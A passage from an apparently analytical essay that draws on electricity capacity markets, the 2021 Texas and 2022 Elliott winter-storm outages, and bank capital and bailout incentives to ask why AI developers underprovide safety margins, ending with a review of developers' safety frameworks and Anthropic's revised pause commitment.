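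Customers' preference for safety can even encourage developers to release early. Choi and colleagues note that the first developer to release may gain extra market share partly because its model has already proved safe in use. Customers who insist on a year of trouble-free operation will favour a developer that released its model a year ago over one that spent that year testing privately.

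## Electricity: paying for power plants that rarely run

Many electricity markets rely on scarcity revenue, the money plants earn when supply is short, to pay for reserves. Storing electricity is expensive, so a power system needs enough plants to meet the highest demand of the year. According to *Capacity Payments in Imperfect Electricity Markets* (Joskow 2007), a typical American system uses all of its capacity in only about 10 to 50 hours a year, and in many years the last few plants may not run at all. These plants have to earn their whole yearly cost in a few hours, which takes very high prices.

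### How the money goes missing

As an invented example that ignores fuel costs, suppose a plant costs $100,000 a year for each megawatt of capacity and runs only during five hours of shortage a year. If electricity sells for $20,000 per megawatt-hour in those hours, the plant earns $100,000 per megawatt and breaks even. If the regulator caps the price at $5,000, the plant earns $25,000 per megawatt, leaving a $75,000 shortfall that economists call missing money.

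| Price cap per megawatt-hour | Income from five hours | Missing money | Shortage hours needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $100,000 | none | 5 |
| $10,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 10 |
| $5,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 | 20 |

With a $5,000 price cap, investors build new plants only once they expect 20 hours of shortage a year. In *Capacity Market Fundamentals*, Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft (2013) calculate the best number of hours by dividing the yearly cost of a megawatt of capacity by the value of lost load, which is what customers would pay to avoid losing a megawatt-hour. If a megawatt costs $100,000 a year and the value of lost load is $20,000, the best number is five. In a system with 20 hours of shortage, another megawatt would save customers $400,000 a year. Below five hours, another megawatt costs more than the blackouts it prevents.

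Five hours a year is an average, and the shortage might come as 50 hours once a decade. Joskow doubts that such swings alone deter investors, because companies build oil and gas projects despite volatile prices. He takes more seriously the fear that governments will change the rules after a plant is built. Holding prices down in just a few hours can wipe out much of the plant's income.

Regulators cap prices partly because most customers don't see the current price and so don't use less when it rises. That lets a large supplier create a shortage by switching plants off. In one example from Cramton and colleagues, the owner of 1,000 MW withholds 100 MW, which raises the price from $350 to $3,050 and the owner's hourly profit from $300,000 to $2.7 million. A cap prevents this but also reduces what plants earn in real shortages.

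Removing the cap would not solve the problem, because in a blackout customers want more power than all the plants can produce, whatever the price. There is then no market price, so the regulator has to choose one. If it sets the price above the value of lost load, investors build too many plants. Joskow adds that operators' emergency measures, such as lowering the voltage or cutting off some customers early, keep prices from reflecting the danger. If the whole network collapses, nobody can deliver power or charge for it, so prices do not reward a plant for preventing the collapse.

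Customers also have trouble buying protection for themselves. Borenstein, Bushnell and Mansur explain in *The Economics of Electricity Reliability* (2023) that in a shortage, operators typically cut off whole neighbourhoods at random, whichever retailers serve them. Customers of a retailer that arranged plenty of supply can lose power along with customers of one that arranged too little, so each retailer has a reason to rely on the others' reserves.

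### Ways to replace it

The most direct remedy is to raise the cap to the value of lost load. Hogan (2016) argues that regulators should give priority to correcting the causes of low shortage prices. High prices also have the advantage of rewarding only plants that run. But estimates of the value of lost load vary widely. Joskow uses $4,000 in his example, which for the plant above would mean accepting 25 hours of shortage a year. Cramton and colleagues use $20,000, which would mean five hours. Governments may also refuse to let the price of power that normally sells for $40 reach $20,000, and investors who expect them to refuse will not build.

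In a capacity market, the regulator instead decides how much capacity the system needs and holds an auction for it. Owners receive a yearly payment for being available, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. With the $5,000 cap, competition should bring the payment down to about $75,000 per megawatt, which replaces the missing money.

Cramton and colleagues recommend combining this payment with a reliability option, a contract that requires the plant's owner to pay customers the difference whenever the market price exceeds a fixed level, such as $300 per megawatt-hour. At a market price of $5,000, the owner owes $4,700 an hour for each megawatt it has sold, whether or not the plant is running. If the plant is running, the owner covers this from the $5,000 it earns and keeps $300, but if the plant is broken, the owner loses the full $4,700. Customers avoid extreme prices, and the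 owner still has a strong reason to have the plant running when prices are high.

But if the cap is too low, the contract also rewards plants that don't work. The owner in the example keeps only $300 in each of the five hours, so it needs a capacity payment of $98,500 to break even. Cramton and colleagues imagine a "cardboard plant" that sells capacity but produces nothing. It would receive the same $98,500, pay out $23,500 over the five hours, and keep $75,000, which equals the missing money. They therefore want the system operator, not the owner, to limit the capacity each plant may sell to its maximum output times the probability that it will be available in a shortage.

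Another remedy is a strategic reserve, in which the operator pays some plants to stay out of the market and calls on them only when the others cannot meet demand. Sweden had such a reserve when Cramton and colleagues wrote. They warn that if the reserve sells power at the last commercial bid, other plants lose the shortage prices they depend on. Investors then build fewer ordinary plants, and total capacity may shrink.

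Operators can also fine plants that fail to deliver. PJM runs the power system for more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., and has a capacity market. It introduced new penalty rules in 2016 in response to a severe cold spell in 2014, according to the American Public Power Association.

### Texas, February 2021

Texas had no capacity market and relied instead on high prices during shortages. In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power plants across the state and its neighbours. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation reported in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) that an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity, nearly half of the state's record winter demand, was unavailable in Texas for more than two days.

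The grid operator cut off as much as 20,000 MW of demand. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected to the outages. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic losses at $80–130 billion.

Across the storm area, frozen equipment caused 44% of the plant failures and fuel problems caused 31%. Most of the fuel problems involved natural gas, because wells and processing equipment had frozen too. The cold was a common cause of these failures, and it also set off a cascade in which some gas facilities lost electricity and shut down, leaving less fuel for the plants still running.

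In the early hours of 15 February, operators had nine minutes to stop another 17,000 MW or so from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the entire Texas grid. They did so by cutting off more customers. Borenstein and colleagues note that the grid still supplied about three quarters of projected consumption.

High prices could have encouraged owners to protect their plants before the freeze, but they could not restart a plant once it had frozen. In the invented example, even with the $5,000 cap, a plant that ran through 48 hours of shortage would earn $240,000 per megawatt, more than twice its yearly cost. FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021) states that protecting four types of component from ice could have reduced the outages in Texas by 67%.

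Owners may have considered such cold too rare to justify the expense, or thought their plants were ready. Of the failures caused by freezing, 81% happened at temperatures above the minimum the plant was supposed to withstand, so those plants had less safety margin than their design figures implied.

Plants far from the severe weather that caused the failures were more useful than extra plants nearby. At the peak, the grids neighbouring Texas imported nearly 13,000 MW from regions further east, where the weather was milder. Texas could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW.

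### Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022

PJM had been paying for capacity for years and had its new penalties in place when Winter Storm Elliott arrived on 23 December 2022. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Overview* (2023) reports that unplanned outages rose from about 12,000 MW that day to about 46,000 MW the next. PJM had less than an hour's notice, or none, of more than 92% of these outages. Utility Dive reported that 24% of PJM's capacity was unexpectedly offline at the peak and that gas plants made up about 70% of the outages.

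A loss of 24% of capacity could hardly have happened if the plants had failed independently. In a system of 1,000 equal plants, each broken 5% of the time, about 50 would be down on average and hardly ever more than 80. A 24% loss would require 240 to be down at once.

PJM still had enough power for its own customers, but not enough to keep helping its neighbours. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) describes how LG&E/KU, a Kentucky utility, was importing 400 MW from PJM until PJM stopped the supply on the afternoon of 23 December. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which had cut off some of its own customers that morning, then sent the same amount but had to withdraw it by six o'clock. Each utility had a neighbour as a backup, but the storm had hit all of them, and LG&E/KU cut off more than 54,000 customers, the first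 time it had done so because of an energy emergency.

Across the eastern grid, 90,500 MW of generating capacity failed at the same time, and operators cut off more than 5,400 MW of demand. Mechanical and electrical faults, which became more common as temperatures fell, caused 41% of the failures, freezing caused 31% and fuel problems caused 24%. The storm also disabled more than 150 of the plants that operators rely on to restart the grid after a total blackout. In over three quarters of the failures caused by freezing, the temperature was again above the plant's documented minimum operating temperature, although FERC and NERC had repeatedly recommended winter preparations after earlier storms.

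The storms are not a clean comparison of markets with and without capacity payments. PJM cut off no customers, and the capacity it had paid for probably helped, but it also drew on reserves from the northeast five times. Texas had few connections to other grids, and its temperatures were further below normal. But during Elliott, paying plants to be available and threatening to fine them did not ensure that they worked in the cold.

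PJM put the penalties at about $1.8 billion, or 83% of the nearly $2.2 billion in capacity payments that the roughly 750 penalized plants and other resources had earned that year. If a storm this severe came once in nine years and payments stayed level, penalties would take back only about 9% of the payments over those nine years. An owner might reasonably decide that protecting its plant wasn't worth the cost. Many owners also challenged the penalties, and FERC later approved a settlement of the complaints, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Info*.

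### Crediting plants that fail together

PJM used to credit a gas or coal plant mainly according to how often it broke down on average. A 100 MW plant that was out of service 5% of the time could sell 95 MW in the capacity auction. That method works if failures are independent, but it doesn't account for many plants failing in the same cold weather.

Suppose that each plant fails 25% of the time in severe cold (an invented figure). An operator that needs 10,000 MW and credits each plant with 95 MW would buy about 105 plants, but in severe cold they would deliver only about 7,900 MW on average. If it credited each plant with 75 MW, it would buy about 133 and get about 10,000 MW on average in severe cold.

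Even this is not enough if the plants all depend on one gas pipeline. Suppose the pipeline freezes in one cold spell out of four. All the plants run in the other three, but none run in the fourth, whether the system has bought 133 or 105. A plant's credit then has to depend on how much it adds when the rest of the system is short. If shortages happen only when the pipeline is frozen, another plant on it deserves no credit, while a plant with its own fuel deserves nearly full credit.

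PJM moved towards this approach after Elliott. To decide how much capacity a plant can sell, it now adjusts the plant's maximum output for its estimated ability to perform "at times of highest system risk" (PJM, 2026). Plants that tend to fail when many others do can therefore sell less capacity than equally reliable plants that fail at other times. This gives owners a reason to protect their plants or arrange separate fuel supplies before a storm, whereas penalties are charged only afterwards. But the adjustment is still an estimate, and a new kind of stress could disable plants that did well in past winters.

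### A shortage at the price cap

Better crediting does not guarantee that enough capacity exists. In July 2026, PJM's auction for the year beginning in June 2028 ended 6,831 MW short of the amount needed to limit shortages to one event in ten years. It was the second auction in a row to fall short, and no earlier auction had fallen short across the whole system. PJM said it could still serve its customers, but with thinner reserves and more risk. It planned to seek FERC's approval for a special purchase of capacity in September.

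The price reached its cap of $325 per megawatt per day, or about $119,000 per megawatt per year. PJM, the governors of its 13 states and FERC had agreed on a cap and a floor to protect customers and investors from large price swings. Total yearly payments were $14.7–16.4 billion in the latest four auctions, up from $2.2–3.9 billion before, according to *PJM Once Again Failed to Acquire the Capacity It Says It Needs* (mestes, 2026).

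A cap on capacity payments can recreate the missing money that those payments were supposed to replace. In *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026), Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy said the system was failing to bring in new capacity and warned of "an intervention doom loop". But the shortfall doesn't prove that the cap was to blame. PJM attributes it to demand growing faster than supply, and a higher price can't produce a power plant quickly. Knowledge Problem's *Energy, AI, and Markets* suggests that a gas turbine may have a seven-year supply chain.

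### What carries over to AI

The main lesson for AI developers is that a reserve counts only if it works under the stress that disables everyone else. Developers could test a fallback model by moving a busy hour's traffic to it while cutting off the suppliers they share with rivals. If a developer has spare capacity for a million users, but capacity for 600,000 of them is in a data centre that its rivals also use, its reserve against a failure of that data centre covers only 400,000 users.

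Spare computing power has an advantage over spare power plants because an AI developer can choose which customers to serve in a shortage. A business that pays for guaranteed access can receive it while others wait. Most electricity customers cannot buy that kind of priority, which is one reason electricity reserves are underfunded.

Caution in AI development is much harder to pay for than spare generating capacity or electricity during a shortage. A power plant's output can be measured in megawatts, and the grid operator PJM can call on a plant and fine its owner if it fails to deliver. No operator has that authority over competing AI developers. Regulators can also set a price for a megawatt-hour during a shortage, even if their estimate of its value is rough. There is no comparable price for another month of testing, and no standard unit for comparing a month of testing at one developer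 with a month at another.

In electricity markets, the closest equivalent to a cautious developer is a customer who is paid to use less power in a shortage. To measure the customer's contribution, the operator must estimate how much power the customer would otherwise have used, and Cramton and colleagues warn that this estimate must be hard to manipulate. The operator can look at the customer's past consumption, but a developer that claims to have delayed a model for safety can offer only its own statement of when it would otherwise have released the model.

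## Banking: capital buffers and the expectation of rescue

A bank's main safety margin is a sum of money, which makes it easier to measure than a developer's caution. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million, using $92 million from depositors and $8 million from shareholders. The $8 million is its capital. If borrowers fail to repay $5 million, the shareholders absorb the whole loss, but if they fail to repay $10 million, the bank can no longer pay its depositors in full.

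Banks lend out their capital along with their deposits, so they also hold liquid reserves, meaning cash and assets they can sell within days, to pay depositors who want their money before borrowers repay. Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender popular with technology companies, lost money on its bonds when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

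A bank's failure also harms people who never dealt with it. A failing bank sells assets in a hurry, which lowers the value of similar assets at other banks. It may owe those banks money, and their depositors may panic. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, add that some services, such as payments, have so few suppliers that customers cannot easily replace one. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much the failure harms others. According to *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* (2014), banks that ignore how their own risks affect other banks take more risk than they would if they decided together.

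### Rescue for many but not for one

Governments often help banks when many fail together, although they would let one fail alone. In March 2008, American regulators arranged for JPMorgan to take over the failing investment bank Bear Stearns, with a loan from the central bank. By October much of the industry was in trouble, and Congress approved $700 billion to support it.

*Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) showed how expecting such a collective rescue can make banks choose the same risks. In its model, two banks each lend to one of two industries. If one bank fails, the other buys it cheaply, and little is lost because the buyer knows how to run a bank. If both fail, no bank is left to buy them, so the government can either rescue them or sell them to outsiders, who would run them less well. It chooses rescue when that costs less.

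Suppose that each industry has a 10% chance of defaulting on its loans, that buying a failed rival is worth $3 billion to the survivor, and that a rescue is worth $5 billion to each bank's owners (invented figures). If the banks lend to different industries, each has a 9% chance of being the only survivor and a 1% chance of failing along with the other. If they lend to the same industry, they fail together 10% of the time. The table shows each bank's expected gain from takeovers and rescues.

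| Banks lend to | Owners keep the full value of a rescue | Government takes half of each rescued bank |
|---|---|---|
| Different industries | $320m | $295m |
| The same industry | $500m | $250m |

With a full rescue, each bank gains $180 million by making the same loans as the other. Its ordinary lending profits are the same on average either way, but the chance that both banks fail together rises from 1% to 10%. At any probability of default, the banks prefer to make the same loans if a rescue is worth more to them than a rival's failure.

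The government would like to promise never to rescue a bank, but nobody would believe it, because a rescue is the cheaper option once both banks have failed. It can instead take an ownership share in each bank it rescues. In the example, any share above 40% makes it better for the banks to choose different loans. But owners left with too small a stake may run the rescued bank badly or enrich themselves at its expense. If they need to keep 70% to behave well, the government can take only 30%, which is too little to stop the banks from copying each other.

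The incentive to copy other banks also depends on size. A large bank may profit from being different because it can buy a small one that fails. A small bank gains nothing from being the only survivor, since it cannot buy a large one, but it may share in a rescue if both fail. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite research finding that American regional banks followed 24 large banks' decisions on lending to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982. That fits the model, but the regional banks may have followed the large ones because they thought those banks knew better. Acharya and Yorulmazer also acknowledge that managers copy each other to protect their reputations.

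Banks that expect a rescue can take more risk, and can also take the same risks as one another. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, study banks that choose how much short-term debt to take on. This debt lets them grow, but they may be unable to renew it in a crisis. The government can help by cutting interest rates. A cut also helps every other borrower, including some with bad projects, and damages the central bank's credibility, so much of the harm is the same however many banks need the cut.

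Suppose this fixed cost is $30 billion and each bank failure costs society $12 billion (invented figures). The government will let two banks fail but will save three. A bank that expects two others to be exposed therefore gains by joining them. As Farhi and Tirole write, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." In beta-factor terms, both p and β rise. Farhi and Tirole recommend a minimum level of liquid reserves or a limit on short-term debt. Splitting large banks into small ones would not help in their model, because many small banks with the same exposure create the same pressure for a rescue.

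*Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* argues that the expectation of rescue can also encourage caution. A bank has less reason to be careful if its rivals' failures can ruin it anyway. If there is a 20% chance of that happening whatever the bank does, its caution is worth a fifth less. A government that protects banks from one another's failures restores the reward for care. This benefit is most likely to outweigh the harm of encouraging risk when failures spread easily and a rescue leaves little for the owners of the banks that caused the trouble.

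### The last bank standing

Perotti and Suarez described an opposing incentive in *Last bank standing* (2002). When a solvent bank takes over a failed one, it faces less competition and earns higher profits. This gives each bank an extra reason to stay solvent, which grows stronger when its rivals take more risk, because they are then more likely to fail. In May 2023, JPMorgan Chase bought most of the failed Californian bank First Republic and said it expected a one-time gain of about $2.6 billion.

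Perotti and Suarez found that a temporary increase in concentration after a bank fails is very effective in reducing risky lending, whereas existing concentration does not reduce it and may increase it. The government can encourage takeovers of failed banks, let the surviving banks earn more for a while, and then admit new competitors.

Whether banks try to outlast one another or fail together depends on whether a bank gains more from surviving its rivals or from being rescued along with them. A surviving bank gains more if it is healthy enough to buy its rivals and competition authorities allow the purchase. It gains less if a rival's failure weakens it too, or if new banks quickly take the failed bank's customers. A rescue is worth less to a bank's owners if the government takes much of their stake.

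Banks that took more risk have sometimes survived crises. The study summarised in No BS Bitcoin's *Survival of the Biggest* covers more than 11,000 banks in 17 countries since 1870. It finds that a country's five largest banks typically gain market share in crises, although they take more risk beforehand than other banks and lose more of their shareholders' money.

A government can also reward caution within a collective rescue. Philippon and Wang (2022), in *Let the Worst One Fail*, accept that governments will rescue banks whenever that is the cheaper option, but point out that governments can still choose which banks to rescue. If they support the best performers and wind up the worst, each bank has a reason to lose less than its rivals, even if it expects the industry as a whole to be rescued. Applying this to AI developers would require a way to tell which had been the least careful.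 Banks can be roughly ranked by their losses, but a developer's lack of caution may not show in its accounts.

### Diversification that makes banks alike

Banks can also become alike without expecting a rescue, by spreading their risks. Suppose two banks can invest in two assets, each of which fails independently 10% of the time. If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, each fails 10% of the time and both fail 1% of the time. If both banks split their money between the two assets, and the failure of one asset is enough to bankrupt them, they fail together whenever either asset fails, which is 19% of the time.

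The result changes if each bank's buffer can absorb a loss on half its portfolio. The diversified banks then fail only when both assets do. The chance of joint failure is 1% with or without diversification, but diversification cuts each bank's risk of failure from 10% to 1%.

The difficult case is the intermediate one, in which diversification makes each bank less likely to fail but makes both more likely to fail together. Suppose each asset has a 9% chance of losing 10% of its value and a 1% chance of losing 30%, and each bank's capital covers a loss of 6% of its portfolio. A bank with only one asset fails 10% of the time. A bank that holds both in equal amounts survives a 10% loss on one of them, which costs it 5% of its portfolio. It fails if either asset loses 30% or both lose 10%, which happens 2.8% of the time.

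Each bank has therefore cut its own risk by almost three quarters, but the chance that both fail has nearly tripled, from 1% to 2.8%. Society is worse off if a joint failure does more than ten times as much damage as a single failure. A regulator can respond by making the banks hold different assets or by requiring enough capital to absorb a severe loss. The second approach lets banks keep the benefits of diversification, but capital costs money.

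### The rules since 2008

After the 2008 crisis, regulators from the main financial centres agreed on stricter capital rules, known as Basel III. The rules measure capital against a bank's assets weighted by risk, so a safe government bond counts for less than a business loan. They also add several layers of capital above the basic minimum.

| Layer of capital | Share of risk-weighted assets | How it works |
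|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 4.5% | Applies at all times |
| Conservation buffer | 2.5% | A bank may use it in bad times but must then limit dividends and bonuses |
| Countercyclical buffer | Usually 0–2.5% | Regulators raise it in booms and lower it in downturns |
| Surcharge for systemically important banks | 1–3.5% | Applies to the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide |

The surcharge addresses the gap between private and social value, since it is highest for the banks whose failure would hurt others most. Basel III also requires large international banks to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. If a sound bank still runs short of cash, the central bank can act as lender of last resort, taking the bank's good assets as collateral.

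Regulators also run stress tests, which estimate how much capital each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. In the United States, the result determines the size of the bank's buffer. Using one scenario for every bank makes the results comparable and can reveal weaknesses that many banks share, but it also encourages them all to prepare for the same disaster. In the Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022, short-term interest rates stayed near zero. A year later, rising rates helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank. The bank was not yet subject to the test, but passing would have shown little about whether it could withstand rising rates.

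Common rules can have the same drawback. The legal scholar Romano (2019) argues that internationally harmonised regulation leads banks to follow similar business strategies, so that a mistake in the rules does damage worldwide. Suppose a rule cuts each of three banks' yearly risk of failure from 2% to 1% but raises β from 10% to 40%. In the beta-factor model, the yearly chance that all three fail together doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, although each bank is safer on its own.

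The economists Jordà, Richter, Schularick and Taylor examined 17 countries from 1870 to 2013 and found that banking systems with more capital did not have fewer crises, but their economies recovered faster afterwards. Capital may still help prevent crises, because banks may hold more of it when they face more danger. The faster recoveries suggest that capital helps mainly after many banks have taken losses, as the second premise of the argument for underprovision would predict.

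A bank can meet a higher capital requirement without adding capital. A bank with $8 million of capital and $100 million of risk-weighted assets can reach a 9% ratio by raising $1 million or by shrinking those assets to about $89 million. Gropp, Mosk, Ongena and Wix studied a 2011 European requirement that applied to only some banks. The affected banks mostly shrank their risk-weighted assets, partly by lending less, and companies that depended on them grew more slowly.

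Regulators have recently loosened some of the rules. In November 2025, American agencies relaxed a separate limit on how much the largest banks can borrow relative to their capital, effective April 2026. In December 2025, the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the banking system's capital from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%, using a slightly broader definition of capital than the table does. Cecchetti and colleagues argue that capital and liquidity requirements need to be recalibrated because AI could speed up withdrawals and make cyber-attacks more frequent and sophisticated.

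### What carries over to AI

The two-asset example applies directly to AI developers that spread their work across several data-centre companies. Suppose three developers share three suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. If each developer splits its work equally among the suppliers and needs all of them to operate, the failure of any supplier stops all three developers, which has about a 3% chance of happening each year. If each developer has enough spare capacity to run on two thirds of its machines, it survives the loss of any one supplier.

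Capital is less useful to an AI developer than to a bank. A bank's losses are in money, so a government can restore its capital over a weekend, before the bank opens on Monday. Money can keep an insolvent developer in business and compensate some victims, but it cannot repair a faulty model overnight or undo a death. For a joint technical failure, developers need backups that already work, such as a fallback model.

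Bank regulators also have far more data, including records of many recessions, which they can use to estimate how many mortgages will go unpaid in another one. AI developers have existed for only a few years, and their models change every few months. Nobody could say with similar confidence how much testing would be equivalent to a capital requirement of 4.5% of a bank's assets.

The argument about collective rescue applies more easily to AI, since it requires only that the government would let one developer fail but not all of them. AI developers, whose models and suppliers already overlap, can also copy each other easily. Similar training data and a shortage of chip makers would produce this overlap even if no developer expected a rescue, so the overlap is not evidence that they do.

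It is less clear whether a last surviving developer would profit, because one company's accident could damage the whole industry. According to *The Big Whine*, an opinion article in The National Memo, an AI disaster would almost certainly ruin the competitors too. If so, a developer would gain little by being safer than its rivals, and even a modest rescue would be worth more than outlasting them.

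### Whether developers expect a rescue

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's executives. ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers* reports that in November 2025 the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could lower the cost of borrowing for data centres and let the company borrow more. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won't Get a Bailout* quotes chief executive Sam Altman on a podcast released the same day: "I do think the government ends up as the insurer of last resort."

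OpenAI and the government soon rejected the idea of a bailout. Altman said that the market should deal with OpenAI if its bets went wrong, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Officials told Bloomberg that they were not considering a financial backstop (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025). David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, also ruled out a federal bailout. The headline of ZeroHedge's *David Sacks Responds To OpenAI* quotes him as saying "If One Fails, Others Will Take Its Place". His reason applies only when one developer fails, so it does not rule out rescuing several that fail together.

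The economist Jason Furman, quoted by TechStory, says AI companies are "not banks" and so are not too big to fail, which is a broader reason to doubt a rescue. They have no depositors who could all demand their money at once. However, their finances are closely linked. Horowitz's opinion article *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 deals in which companies invested in or lent to their own customers. The deals involved about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt. A fall in demand for AI could therefore hurt many of these companies at once, even if their models worked perfectly.

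A government stake in OpenAI could make a rescue more likely. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) relays reports that Altman had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, and that Anthropic had held no such talks. The Decoder notes that a government that owns shares has a reason to protect them with public money. Such a stake would also do little to discourage developers from copying each other, because it reduces the owners' gains equally whether the company fails or survives. A stake taken only in a rescue would make failure less attractive than survival.

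Help can also take less visible forms. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, describe a White House call in November 2026 for federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents, which they regard as a covert bailout. Such limits could weaken a developer's reason to prevent harm. But if the limits apply whether a developer fails alone or with others, they give it no extra reason to resemble its rivals.

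Opposition to a rescue has grown too. In January 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Altman when OpenAI would seek a taxpayer bailout, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026). In October, progressive House members drafted a resolution against bailing out AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*. Like any promise not to rescue, such a resolution would be hardest to keep when many companies were failing.

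Market prices are better evidence than speeches of whether lenders expect a rescue, because lenders who expect one charge less. Horowitz cites a Reuters report that insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, cost 13.14% of the insured amount per year. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, that price implies a yearly default risk of about 22%. These lenders did not regard a rescue of CoreWeave as certain. But CoreWeave is a supplier, and the price of insuring its debt does not show what lenders expect if the leading developers fail together.

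Researchers have used market prices to study whether investors expect banks to be rescued. In 1984, after the American government rescued Continental Illinois, a regulator announced that some banks were too big to fail. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study by O'Hara and Shaw that found the announcement increased the value of the largest banks. A similar study could compare AI companies' share and bond prices before and after Friar's remark and the official denials that followed. Even a clear effect would show only what investors expected. To show that developers had become less careful, researchers would also need to find that the developers most likely to be rescued held less cash, took on more debt or tested their models less.

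## How much margin AI developers hold now

AI developers publish no figure comparable to a bank's capital ratio. The main evidence about their caution is their safety policies and the work they stopped in 2026. Public evidence about their reserves is scarcer and comes mostly from outages and shortages.

### Thresholds without a measured distance

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025. These documents typically describe dangerous abilities, such as helping people with basic training to make a biological weapon. A threshold is the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A developer has a safety margin if its safeguards are ready before a model reaches the threshold, or if it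 stops while the model is still some way below it.

Anthropic used to put a number on that distance. Its first policy, from 2023, included a buffer so that tests would give warning while a model's effective compute was still sixfold below the threshold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training method, so tripling both gives a ninefold increase. A fixed buffer gives less warning when progress is faster. At ninefold growth a year, the example rate in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a sixfold buffer would last about ten months. If AI itself doubled the pace of progress, growth would be 81-fold a year and the buffer would last about five months.

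Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024. It admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict the distance to a threshold with confidence. A developer cannot measure that distance if it cannot tell whether a model has already crossed the threshold, and in February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research. It added that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

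The July 2026 version of the policy still contains figures, but they define the thresholds, not the distance to them. For example, models cross the current threshold for automated research if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

OpenAI's margin depends on when safeguards must be in place. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability must have safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability must have them during development, according to The Decoder. OpenAI says an internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. A forum commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that it was very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse would have to provide. In August 2026, OpenAI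 announced that it was rewriting the framework.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, writes that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a threshold (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added another set of capability levels to track in some areas. Applying safeguards early creates a margin, but its size depends on how early they are applied.

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model counts as a critical risk only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this threshold could exclude an extremely dangerous model because a rival's model was just as dangerous. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the threshold in practice.

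### Anthropic's promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's early policies committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

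The rewrite of 24 February 2026 dropped that unconditional pledge. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to follow. Anthropic promises to delay a model only in certain situations. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

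| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| One rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
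| Several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the conditions in the other three, though the policy does not state it. It is also the situation with the least caution in the race models. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and stresses that it remains free to do so. But it always had that freedom, and the old pledge mattered because employees and critics could hold the company to it.

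The second promise can only preserve caution that developers already have. If three developers have all made it and start with strong safeguards, none is allowed to fall behind the others, but if they all start with weak ones, none has to improve, because the promise binds each developer only once the others are already careful.

Anthropic says it made the change because a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. This argument matches Polborn's 2025 model but not Gan's, in which a pause by one developer would still reduce the danger. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

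Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and must acknowledge when those risks are high even if rivals' models pose similar ones. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting safety margin was large enough.

### Rules that depend on rivals' safeguards

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax a safeguard if rivals already pose the same risk. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations refer to this idea, explicitly or implicitly. Microsoft and Amazon do so only by comparing their models with other available tools.

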